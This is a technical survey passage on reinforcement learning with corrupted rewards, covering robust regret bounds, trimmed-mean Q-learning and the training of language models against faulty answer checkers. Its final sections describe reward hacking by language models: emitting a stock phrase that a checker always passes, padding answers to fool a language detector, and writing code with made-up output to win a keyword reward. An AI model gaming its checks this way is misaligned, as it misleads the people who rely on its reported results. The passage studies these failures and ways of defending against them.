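### Why ordinary least squares loses more

In linear MDPs, COBE with LSVI-UCB has a regret of order √(d³K) + d√(K · Σ cₖ²), where cₖ is the size of the corruption in episode k. The second term depends on how the adversary distributes its corruption across episodes. Suppose the total corruption C is 10,000 over a million episodes. If every episode has a corruption of 0.01, √(K · Σ cₖ²) is 10,000. If 10,000 episodes have a corruption of 1 each and the rest are clean, it is 100,000, the same as √(CK).

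Wei and colleagues show with an example that least squares itself causes this loss. Each action is a number a, and its reward is w·a with true w = 1. In the first 10,000 rounds, the learner chooses between 1 and −1, and the adversary reverses the sign of every reward. Afterwards, the choices are 0.1 and −0.1, and the rewards are uncorrupted. Least squares weights each sample by a², so a later sample has only a hundredth of the influence of a corrupted one. The learner therefore needs a million uncorrupted rounds before its estimate of w turns positive. In a run of a million rounds, it keeps choosing the wrong action to the end, and loses 20,000 in the corrupted rounds and 198,000 in the uncorrupted ones.

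Increasing the bonus does not help here, even if the learner is given C. The range of plausible values for w is centred on the wrong estimate, so the learner still selects the wrong sign.

### Giving uncertain samples less weight

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, correct this by changing the regression. They extend a method for linear bandits by He and colleagues (2022), and the offline method of Ye and Yang uses a similar idea. The algorithm, CR-LSVI-UCB, works backwards through the steps of an episode. At each step it fits a function f to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and minimises

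Σ (f(s, a) − target)²/σ², with σ² = max(1, u(s, a)/α).

Here u(s, a) measures how uncertain the prediction was when the agent collected the sample. It is large if functions that agree on the earlier data can still disagree on this state and action. The agent also uses this kind of measure as its exploration bonus, so it favors actions with uncertain predictions but gives the resulting samples less weight when fitting the data.

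With these weights, each corrupted reward can disturb the fit by at most about α times the size of its corruption, so together they can disturb it by at most about αC. The agent sets α proportional to 1/C, which keeps the total disturbance within a fixed limit however large C is.

In the example above, C is 20,000 because each reversal changes a reward by 2. If the logarithmic factors are set to 1, a later sample has about a tenth of a false sample's influence, up from a hundredth. The estimate of w turns positive after about 83,000 honest rounds, and the total loss falls from 218,000 to about 37,000.

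For linear MDPs with total reward per episode scaled to at most 1, the regret is of order

√(H²d³K) + HdC.

For nonlinear functions, Ye and colleagues replace Hd with the eluder dimension summed over the H steps. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which no pair's value is predictable from the pairs before it. It is about d for linear functions and at most of order d² for quadratic ones. A nonlinear class, unlike a linear one, might not contain rescaled versions of its members, so weights could inflate the total uncertainty. The proof avoids this by grouping samples with similar weights, so that the weights nearly cancel within each group. The method runs in reasonable time if the weighted regression does.

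The adversary sees each action before corrupting the reward or next state. The theorem bounds regret in the corrupted environment. Ye and colleagues note that, for regret on true rewards, the total corruption C needs to count only changes to the outcomes of actions the agent took.

If the corrupted share ε stays constant, the lasting loss is of order Hdε. With ten steps and ten features (H = d = 10), this is 0.1 at ε = 0.1% and reaches the maximum of 1 at ε = 1%. The dependence on dε is consistent with the earlier search tree example, where an exploring agent loses most of the reward once d is of order 1/ε.

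The agent needs an upper limit on C. If the true C is below the limit, the bound holds with the limit in place of C; otherwise, the theorem gives no guarantee. A limit of √K adds little regret when there is no attack, but for K = 1,000,000 it covers only 1,000 fully corrupted episodes. Against an adversary that moves first, COBE can choose the limit automatically, giving regret of order Hd^1.5√K + HdC. Combining COBE with an algorithm called VARLin also gives a regret bound in which corruption is an added term, but with factors of d^4.5 and d⁴, and nobody knows how to run this combination efficiently.

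The table compares the methods. It gives only the dependence on C and K.

| Method | Value-based in the strict sense | Adversary decides | C known | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C | yes, among permitted actions | before the episode | no | C√K + C² |
| BARBAR-RL, only rewards falsified | no | before the episode | no | √K + C |
| BARBAR-RL, transitions altered too | no | before the episode | no | √K + C² |
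| Permanent policy elimination | no | after each action | no | √K + C² |
| COBE with robust UCBVI | yes | before the episode | no | √K + C |
| CR-LSVI-UCB | yes | after each action | upper limit | √K + C |

### Was FPG the first method for a constant share?

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues presented FPG as the first method with a meaningful guarantee when the adversary corrupts a constant share of episodes. The claim is fair relative to SUPERVISED.C, whose C√K bound is uninformative in that case, but several other bounds of the time were informative.

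Wei and colleagues list a bound of (1 + C)^(1/4)K^(3/4) by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), whose method was designed for environments that change over time. At C = εK, this bound allows an average loss of order ε^(1/4), the same power as in FPG's guarantee, and it also covers altered transitions. Lykouris and colleagues mention work by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) that achieves near-optimal regret when an adversary sets the rewards and the transitions stay fixed. Measuring regret in true rather than falsified rewards adds at most 2C to such a bound, so at C = εK the average loss that remains as K grows is of order ε. Chen and colleagues obtained the linear term S|A|Cʳ in the same year as FPG.

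All three results assume that the adversary moves before the agent, and they either limit the size of its changes or count that size toward the total corruption. The claim for FPG must therefore be narrowed to an adversary that sees the action and may report any number as a reward. Ye and colleagues have since covered part of this case, with a loss linear in ε and no reset distribution. But their method, like Ye and Yang's offline method, needs a limit on C, which a single huge false reward can exceed unless the agent can clip rewards. FPG requires neither a limit on C nor clipping, but it needs a reset distribution with a small κ.

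Wei and colleagues summarise the 2021 policy gradient result as a regret of √((1 + C)K), provided that κ is bounded. Its dependence on ε matches that of natural policy gradient with bounded rewards, whose loss is of order √ε, but FPG's ε^(1/4) would correspond to C^(1/4)K^(3/4). The summary also overstates the speed of learning. Without corruption it gives a regret of √K, but a method that needs on the order of α⁻⁶ episodes for accuracy α has a regret of order K^(5/6).

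### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent progress has mostly concerned simpler problems or narrower adversaries. In October 2026, Di and Gu settled the case of linear bandits in which one adversary changes the rewards from round to round and another corrupts the observed reward after seeing the action. When the total corruption C is known, their algorithm has regret of order √(dK log|A|) + dC. The corruption term matches a proven lower bound, and the first term improves on the previous best by a factor of about d when the number of actions is moderate. The algorithm is a form of FTRL, so it belongs with policy optimization, and it covers only single-state problems.

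*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) gives a regret bound that still multiplies the corruption C by the number of rounds K. It studies contextual bandits, where each round presents a new situation but actions do not influence later situations. The adversary chooses the corrupted rounds in advance. The regret is of order √(KD(C + log|F|)), where D measures the difficulty of exploration and |F| is the number of candidate reward functions. With C = 10,000, K = 1,000,000 and D at least 1, this is at least 0.1 per round. Choosing the learner's settings also requires knowing C.

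For full MDPs with fixed transitions, policy optimization has advanced further. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) extends the bound U + √(UC) to agents that observe only the total loss of an episode. In their work on partly adversarial transitions, Schlisselberg and colleagues still place the methods of Lykouris, Chen and Wei in the main line of research on altered transitions. They also include a 2023 result that achieves regret of √K + C, measured in the corrupted environment.

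Few experiments have tested these methods. The papers by Chen and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues contain none in their main text, and there appears to be no published comparison with FPG under the same attack. So it is unknown how much corruption an optimistic learner with a widened bonus or weighted regression can withstand on tasks like controlling the simulated robots.

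## Q-learning with trimmed reward estimates

The guarantees of the optimistic methods above weaken as the total corruption grows. Robust Async-Q (Maity and Mitra, ICML 2026) has the same aim as FPG and tolerates false rewards of any size, even if their share never falls. It is a value-based method that differs from Q-learning mainly in that each update uses a robust average of all past rewards for the state and action, instead of the latest reward alone.

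### One false reward in ordinary Q-learning

Q-learning moves the entry Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so adding B to a reward moves the entry by αB. How long the error lasts depends on its sign. Suppose the recommender has learned that an essay is worth 3 clicks when the visitor is interested, and that α = 0.1. A false reward of −10,000 lowers this entry by about 1,000. The maximum in later updates then comes from the quiz entry, so each further essay removes a tenth of the error, and about 66 essays bring it below 1. After a false reward of +10,000, the inflated entry is the maximum, so it appears in its own target and each essay removes only 1% of the error. Bringing the error below 1 then takes about 690 essays.

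Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that if false rewards keep arriving, Q-learning with suitably shrinking steps converges to the Q function for the average rewards with the false ones included. In their example, going left from the first state earns 1, going right earns −1, and both directions are equally good afterwards. Suppose each reward is false with probability 1%, and the adversary then reports −299 for left and +299 for right. The average rewards become −2 and +2, so the learner goes right. The adversary can make the error arbitrarily large by reporting larger false rewards.

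### From stored rewards to an update

Robust Async-Q collects data with a fixed behaviour policy, which gives every action in every state some probability. Each time step has four parts.

1. The agent takes action a in state s, observes a reward and the next state, and adds the reward to its list for the pair (s, a).
2. It computes a trimmed mean of the whole list.
3. If this estimate lies outside a range from −G to G, the agent uses 0 instead.
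4. It makes the ordinary Q-learning update with the result in place of r.

The behaviour policy does not depend on the Q table, so false rewards cannot influence which data the agent collects next, unlike in policy gradient methods. The drawback is that the agent follows the behaviour policy throughout learning, even if it earns little reward.

The range in part 3 guards against rare failures of the trimmed mean, whose accuracy holds only with high probability. During an initial burn-in period G is 0, so the table stays at its starting value of 0. After that,

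G = Cσ · (√(4 log(8/δ′)/(3λt)) + √p) + max(R, σ).

Here t is the current time step, λ is the share of time steps the agent spends on the rarest state-action pair, σ bounds the standard deviation of honest rewards, and R bounds their mean. The constant C is about 100, and δ′ = δ/(4n), where n is the total number of steps and δ is the overall probability of failure. The range shrinks as t grows, but with R = σ = 1 and p = 1% it never becomes narrower than ±11, so the trimmed mean has to do most of the filtering.

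The burn-in lasts 104/(3λ) · log(8S|A|n/δ′) steps. With 100 equally common state-action pairs, a million steps and δ = 5%, that is about 134,000 steps.

### The trimmed mean

The agent splits its list of rewards in half. It sorts the first half and takes a low and a high cut-off from it. It then clips the values in the second half to these cut-offs and averages them. Taking the cut-offs from separate data keeps them independent of the uncorrupted rewards in the average.

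Suppose a recommender rewarded for sales has 20 rewards for one state-action pair, two of them false. The cut-offs here are the second-lowest and second-highest values in the first half of the rewards, 1 and 4.

| Values | Rewards |
|---|---|
| First half, sorted | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 1,000 |
| Second half | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 10,000 |
| Second half after trimming | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |

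The trimmed mean is 2.3, close to the 2.06 average of the 18 honest rewards, while the plain average of all 20 rewards is 552. The trimmed mean would still be 2.3 if the reward of 10,000 were ten million.

The actual algorithm sets its cut-offs a share 12p from each end of the sorted list, plus an allowance for small samples. With p = 1%, the agent trims about the lowest and highest 12% of values. If a share z of honest values lies beyond a cut-off, that cut-off is at most about σ/√z from the mean. The false rewards together therefore shift the estimate by at most about p · σ/√(12p), or 0.29σ√p. Trimming honest rewards can shift it by up to about σ√(12p), or 3.5σ√p, so it accounts for most of the worst-case error.

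This error can be serious when most uncorrupted rewards are zero. Suppose 10% of visitors click one article, 5% click another, and nobody attacks. With p set to 1%, the upper cut-off is 0 for both articles, so the agent estimates both click rates as 0. When rewards have a known range, as clicks do, the agent can estimate them better by clipping rewards to that range and averaging them all. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* proves that the error from corruption is then of order p instead of √p.

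The algorithm takes p as an input. An upper bound on p also works, but the bound then replaces p in the guarantee. FPG's theorem, by contrast, requires a bound on the honest noise but no knowledge of ε. There is also little room to overestimate p. A bound of 4% puts the cut-offs 48% from each end, which makes the trimmed mean nearly a median. Above about 4.2%, the cut-offs cross and the procedure no longer makes sense, although Maity and Mitra define their corruption model for any p below 1/2. Their 2024 paper trims a smaller share, 8p, and states the corresponding limit of 1/16.

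The allowance for small samples is also so large that, in the example with 100 pairs and p = 1%, the cut-offs are in the right order only once a pair has about 7,900 rewards. That takes about 790,000 steps, far more than the burn-in. A longer burn-in should fix the argument without changing the rates.

### How the error depends on p and on rare pairs

Let e be the largest error of any entry in the final table, compared with the optimal Q function, and e₀ the largest error at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, Maity and Mitra bound e by a quantity of order

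e₀/n + σ̃ log n/(λ^(3/2)(1 − γ)^(5/2)) · √(log(S|A|n/δ)/n) + σ̃√p/(λ(1 − γ)),

where σ̃ is the larger of R and σ. The first two terms vanish as n grows, at the 1/√n rate of ordinary Q-learning without corruption. The last term remains, but it does not depend on the size of the false rewards. Its factor √p/(1 − γ) matches the lower bound described earlier, which does not contain 1/λ.

The factor 1/λ makes the guarantee weak for large tables. If R = σ = 1, no Q value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the last term is informative only when √p is below λ, ignoring constants. With 100 equally common pairs, p has to be below 0.01%, and with 1,000 pairs below 0.0001%. The limit is lower still if the behaviour policy rarely reaches some pairs, as random actions would on the combination lock. Robust Async-Q depends on good coverage, as natural policy gradient and FPG do, but its requirement is stricter because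 λ covers every pair in the table, whereas κ concerns only the states that the best policy visits.

A bound on e also limits the loss from always picking the action with the highest estimate. In each state, that action is at most 2e worse than the best one. These losses add up over the effective horizon, so this policy's value is at most 2e/(1 − γ) below optimal.

### Unknown reward statistics and correlated data

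Setting the range G requires bounds on the mean and variance of honest rewards. A second version, Robust Async-RAQ, replaces these bounds with tᵇ, where t is the time step, because tᵇ eventually exceeds any constant. If the true bound is 1,000 and b = 5, tᵇ exceeds it at the fourth step. The corruption term stays the same, and the learning term grows from σ̃ to σ̃^(1+1/(2b)), apart from a constant that depends on b. Maity and Mitra recommend values of b between 5 and 10.

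The range now grows instead of shrinking. After a million steps with b = 5, it extends beyond 10³⁰, so it hardly restricts the estimates. This also complicates the proof, because the standard inequality for sums of random changes uses the largest possible change, which is too large here to give a useful bound. Maity and Mitra instead use a 1987 inequality by Shamir and Spencer, which combines a crude limit that always holds with a much smaller one that holds with high probability.

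Both versions at first assume that each state is drawn independently from the long-run distribution of the behaviour policy. In practice, consecutive states come from one trajectory and are correlated. To reduce this correlation, both versions can use only every τ-th sample, where τ is about log₂(2n/δ) times the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on the current one. With high probability, the remaining samples are indistinguishable from independent ones.

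The learning term increases by a factor of √τ, and the corruption term does not change. With a million steps, δ = 5% and a mixing time of 10 steps, the agent uses one sample in 260, or about 3,800 in total. It needs a value or estimate of the mixing time as well as λ.

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies the simpler task of estimating the value of a fixed policy from such a trajectory. It uses a median of group averages and proves that some error from corruption is unavoidable.

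### Updating in batches

In July 2026, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* removed the factor 1/λ from the corruption term. Its algorithm, BR-Async-Q, keeps the Q-table fixed while it collects a long batch of data, then computes one robust estimate for each state-action pair and updates all entries at once. Averaging over a batch makes each update less noisy. The remaining error is of order σ√p/(1 − γ), which matches the lower bound.

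With σ = 1, p = 1%, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this error is 1 and the highest possible value is 10. The resulting bound on suboptimality is 20, which is too large to be informative. The bound becomes informative only when p is below 0.25%, and the constants lower this limit much further. The theorem also requires long batches, so in the example with 100 pairs it applies only from about 64 million steps, during which the agent makes 360 updates.

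BR-Async-Q also tolerates false reports of the next state. If these occur with probability q per step, they add an error of order σ̃q/(1 − γ)². The error is linear in q because the agent knows the range of its Q values and can clip to that range. The false reports affect only what the agent records, and the environment continues from the true state, unlike when a bot conducts the whole visit.

### Simulations with extreme false rewards

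Maity and Mitra tested Robust Async-Q in a simulated grid with 25 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.7. The adversary subtracted 10,000 from the reward in 0.1% to 1% of steps. Over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while Robust Async-Q converged to a neighbourhood of the correct values. In another test without corruption, heavy-tailed rewards alone degraded ordinary Q-learning.

The grid attack is less harmful than the errors suggest. At p = 1%, it lowers every average reward by 100, so all Q values eventually fall by 100/(1 − 0.7), or about 333. This error is about ten times the highest honest value, which is about 33, but it does not change the order of the actions.

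Three further tests on standard tasks used attacks that do aim to change the agent's behaviour. The adversary falsified the most important reward in each task with probability 10%, 20% or 30%. The robust versions again stayed closer to the correct solution than ordinary Q-learning. The last column below shows the average reward at 30% corruption if the agent simply clips rewards to their normal range. This calculation is not in the paper.

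| Task | Honest reward | False reward | Average with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1 for reaching the goal | as low as −10⁹ | 0.7 |
| CliffWalking | −100 for stepping off the cliff | as high as 10⁵ | −70 |
| Taxi | 20 for a correct drop-off | as low as −10⁶ | 11 |

With clipping, the goal and the drop-off still earn a positive reward, and the cliff still carries a heavy penalty. So these tests, like the MuJoCo experiment with FPG-TRPO, do not show that the more elaborate filter was necessary. The theoretical cut-offs also do not exist when corruption is 10% or more, so the experiments must have used a different trimming level.

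The tests of BR-Async-Q also used far smaller batches than its theorem requires. They had 100 states, 40 actions and batches of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, which is at most 2.5 steps per state-action pair on average. The theorem would require batches of nearly seven million steps. No published experiment appears to compare either algorithm with FPG.

### Corruption per step and per episode

Robust Async-Q and FPG both allow false rewards of any size, but FPG's adversary has more control. Robust Async-Q assumes Huber contamination, in which chance determines at each step whether the reward is false. Its adversary chooses the value of a false reward but not when one occurs, and it cannot change the transitions. FPG's adversary chooses which episodes to falsify and can also change the transitions.

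If p = 1% and every episode has 100 steps, an episode has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one false reward. If episodes stop at random after 100 steps on average, as they do in FPG with γ = 0.99, the chance is about 50%. Both figures are far above FPG's breakdown point of at most 1/16. To keep the share of affected 100-step episodes below 1/16, p would have to be below about one in 1,550 steps.

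FPG is more vulnerable to scattered errors than Robust Async-Q because it adds up the rewards of an episode, so one false reward can distort the total. Robust Async-Q stores each reward separately, so if one of 100 rewards is false, it can still use the other 99.

Robust Async-Q would be more vulnerable to an adversary that could choose which steps to corrupt. The coin makes about a share p of every pair's rewards false, however rare the pair is. Suppose the adversary instead targets a pair that accounts for 1% of steps. With p set to 1%, the agent places the upper cut-off 12% from the top of the list. If the adversary falsifies slightly more than 12% of this pair's rewards, which is only about 0.12% of all steps, the cut-off is itself a false reward. With R = σ = 1, the adversary can then push the pair's estimate up to the limit G of about 11, although no honest mean exceeds 1. FPG's adversary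 can do even more, since with ε = 1% it can falsify all the rewards of a pair that appears in only 1% of episodes.

The 2024 version by Maity and Mitra lets the adversary choose which rounds to corrupt, as long as the corrupted share of rounds so far never exceeds p. This works because the agent observes a fresh reward for every state-action pair in every round, so the adversary cannot concentrate on a rare pair. Such data usually requires a simulator, as does a good reset distribution.

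## Policy gradient training of language models with faulty reward checkers

Developers use policy gradient methods to train language models on mathematics and programming problems. The model writes an answer, and an automatic checker returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The checker may compare the final answer with a reference, run the model's program on a set of tests, or use another language model to grade the answer. All three kinds of checker make mistakes, usually without being attacked.

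Checkers differ in whether they tend to reject right answers or accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on the MATH-500 set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Tests for programs also tend to accept wrong solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, an attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

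These false rewards stay between 0 and 1, but the √ε guarantee for natural policy gradient is uninformative at such error rates. Whether training still works depends mostly on whether the errors are random.

### The group-relative update

An answer can be thousands of words long, but the reward arrives only at the end. The prompt can therefore serve as the state and the whole answer as a single action, so each episode has one step.

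The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all eight receive the same reward, the group has no effect on the update.

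### Random errors shrink the gradient

Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability a and fails a right one with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so

E[observed reward] = a + (1 − a − b) · true reward.

If a checker passes wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, the expected reward is a + (1 − a − b)r, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy gradient is the expected product of the reward and ∇log π. The constant a adds nothing to it, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and so ∇log π averages to zero. This leaves the true gradient multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.7 of its true length. If a + b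 = 1, the verdicts carry no information, and if a + b exceeds 1, the gradient reverses.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, s, which changes the factor of 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that right and wrong answers then differ in expected advantage by (1 − a − b)/s. Errors also affect s. The table applies this formula to large groups, again with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

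| Share of the model's answers that are right | Difference with a perfect checker | Difference with errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.7 | 0.17 |

Learning slows most on questions the model almost never or almost always solves. When only 1% of its answers to a question are right, 93% of the answers the checker passes are wrong, and when 99% are right, 96% of the answers it fails are correct. The expected update for any single question still points in the right direction. But each update combines many questions, and the errors reduce the weight of very hard and very easy ones, so the direction of the combined update can shift somewhat.

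Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as a + b is below 1. They estimate that training takes about twice as long when 1 − a − b is 0.5. Their formulas imply a larger delay late in training. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls like 1/t², where t is the number of updates. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the share falls only like 1/t. Cutting that share tenfold then takes ten times as many updates, rather than about three times as many with a perfect checker.

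To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Accuracy rose when 1 − a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. With a fixed amount of training, slower learning produces a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 after training with clean rewards. At 1 − a − b = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes.

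### Correcting for known error rates

If a and b are known, the learner can try to undo their effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

The backward correction replaces the observed reward with (observed reward − a)/(1 − a − b). With the numbers above, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. The forward correction uses only b, weighting a pass by b and a fail by b − 1. Here those weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so right answers average 0 and wrong ones −0.7. Since lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of right ones, the expected update again points in the direction that correct rewards would give.

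Both corrections only shift and rescale the observed reward. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's subtraction and division would cancel these corrections entirely, so they divide by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation. The backward version still subtracts the average of the other answers in the group, which removes the shift a. This leaves the uncorrected reward with a different normalisation and a larger step. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the algorithmic correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

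The step size can still matter because GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Checker errors weaken the reward gradient but not the penalty, so a model trained without correcting for them may end up closer to where it started.

Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on the natural errors of a rule-based checker, which were neither random nor adversarial. A small language model, TinyV, rechecked a random tenth of the rejected answers, and the learner estimated b from how many of these rejections TinyV reversed. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem.

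| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Rechecking only | Rechecking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. When each model had eight attempts per problem, the correction helped two of the four models and slightly hurt the others.

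In another test by Cai and colleagues, the checker passed 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. Without correction, training reduced the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The backward correction does not distinguish false verdicts from true ones, so its gain must come from the changed normalisation and step size. An uncorrected learner with the same normalisation would be a fairer comparison.

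### How answer-dependent errors turn the gradient

The derivation fails if the checker's errors depend on something in the answer besides its correctness. Cai and colleagues show that the update then contains an extra term, the covariance between these errors and ∇log π. This term can point in any direction, and knowing the average error rates is not enough to remove it.

Suppose a model makes an honest attempt in 99% of its answers and is right in 20% of those. In the other 1%, it writes a stock phrase instead of a solution, and the checker always passes it. The checker makes no other errors, so it passes only 1.25% of wrong answers and fails no right ones, and 1 − a − b is 0.99. But the phrase gets a reward of 1, while an honest attempt gets 0.2 on average. If each update multiplies probabilities by exp(reward), as natural policy gradient does with a step size of 1, the phrase makes up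 more than half of all answers after six updates. True accuracy then falls towards zero unless the model learns to solve the problems first. If the checker instead passed a random 1.25% of wrong answers, the phrase would disappear.

The checker's flaw has the same effect as an adversary that sees the action, even though nobody is attacking the checker. The corruption also has no fixed budget. False rewards rise from 1% of the total to nearly 100% by the end, because the model produces more of the answers that trigger them. Guarantees under the ε-contamination model do not cover this case because they require the average share of false rewards to stay below ε.

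An outlier filter does not help either, because a false reward of 1 has the same value as a true one. On a hard question where one of eight answers is correct, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38, so a filter that removes the most extreme sample would discard the only correct answer. A filter could instead look for samples that update the model in a similar direction, but correct answers that share a method do that too.

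### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested the effects of such errors by adding known flaws to a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With the perfect checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost every right answer failed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

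Systematic false passes did more damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, nearly all answers passed after about 50 updates, and accuracy stopped improving. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false passes at the start but a worse final result, probably because it trained the models to give answers that were too high or too low.

In other runs, the checker passed any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. The model could put "Certainly" before a proper calculation, but to use "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

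Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the rewarded behaviour occurs before training and by its average advantage under the true reward. Frequent behaviours with negative advantage led to collapse, while those with positive advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare behaviours with negative advantage tended to disappear. The stock phrase above persists because the checker always passes it and seldom passes genuine attempts.

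Using the perfect checker for one update in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second update. In most cases the models kept the rewarded behaviour and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These flaws were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi also describe collapses in training that used real language models as judges. In one case, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

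### Wrong reference answers

A checker can also work perfectly but have the wrong reference answer for a question. The error then affects every answer to that question, but the model cannot use a stock phrase to trigger it on other questions. Studies disagree about how much harm this does.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaces reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated this for up to 70% of questions in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast when the rewards for whole questions were reversed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed and 75.9% with none, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. At 30%, the factor 1 − a − b is 0.4, so the theory for random errors predicts only slower learning.

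*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also finds that noise mainly affects learning speed as long as the verdicts remain informative, though it notes that language model judges' errors are neither uniform nor independent. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that this kind of training is robust. It finds that corrections that assume independent errors do not significantly improve results when the errors depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi report that its loss on MATH-500 was 9 points when every label was wrong. Such a small loss suggests that some of the improvement on this benchmark does not depend on correct rewards, which would make a high tolerance for errors less impressive.

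### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

When the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, the whole reward function is a proxy that only partly agrees with the true one, so it may not be possible to identify individual verdicts as false. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and true rewards have a known correlation ρ over the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Their max-min method looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all reward functions that have this correlation with the proxy.

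Let the proxy have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let g be the new policy's average proxy reward. Let L be how often the new policy takes an action in a state, divided by how often the reference policy does. The average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy is the chi-squared divergence χ², which measures how far the new policy has moved. In the worst case, its true reward, compared with the reference policy and in standard deviations, is

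ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

The first term is the improvement that the proxy supports. The second covers the part of the true reward that the proxy does not capture. In the worst case, this part is lowest wherever the new policy has moved further than the proxy explains.

Under the initial policy, the checker's verdict has a correlation of 0.97 with correctness. A policy that always writes the stock phrase and a policy that always answers correctly both pass every time, so g is 1.95 for each. The reference policy writes the phrase in 1% of answers and is right in about 20%, so χ² is 99 for the phrase policy and about 4 for the correct policy. Their worst-case values are −0.50 and +1.77. The phrase policy is therefore rejected under the max-min objective, although the checker scores the two policies equally. Its true reward would fall by exactly 0.50, the same as its worst-case value.

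Liu and colleagues prove that the true improvement is at least the value of the formula if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the new policy does only things the reference policy could also do. If the new policy does anything else, the worst case has no lower limit. In practice, a neural network estimates L from samples, and PPO maximises the objective.

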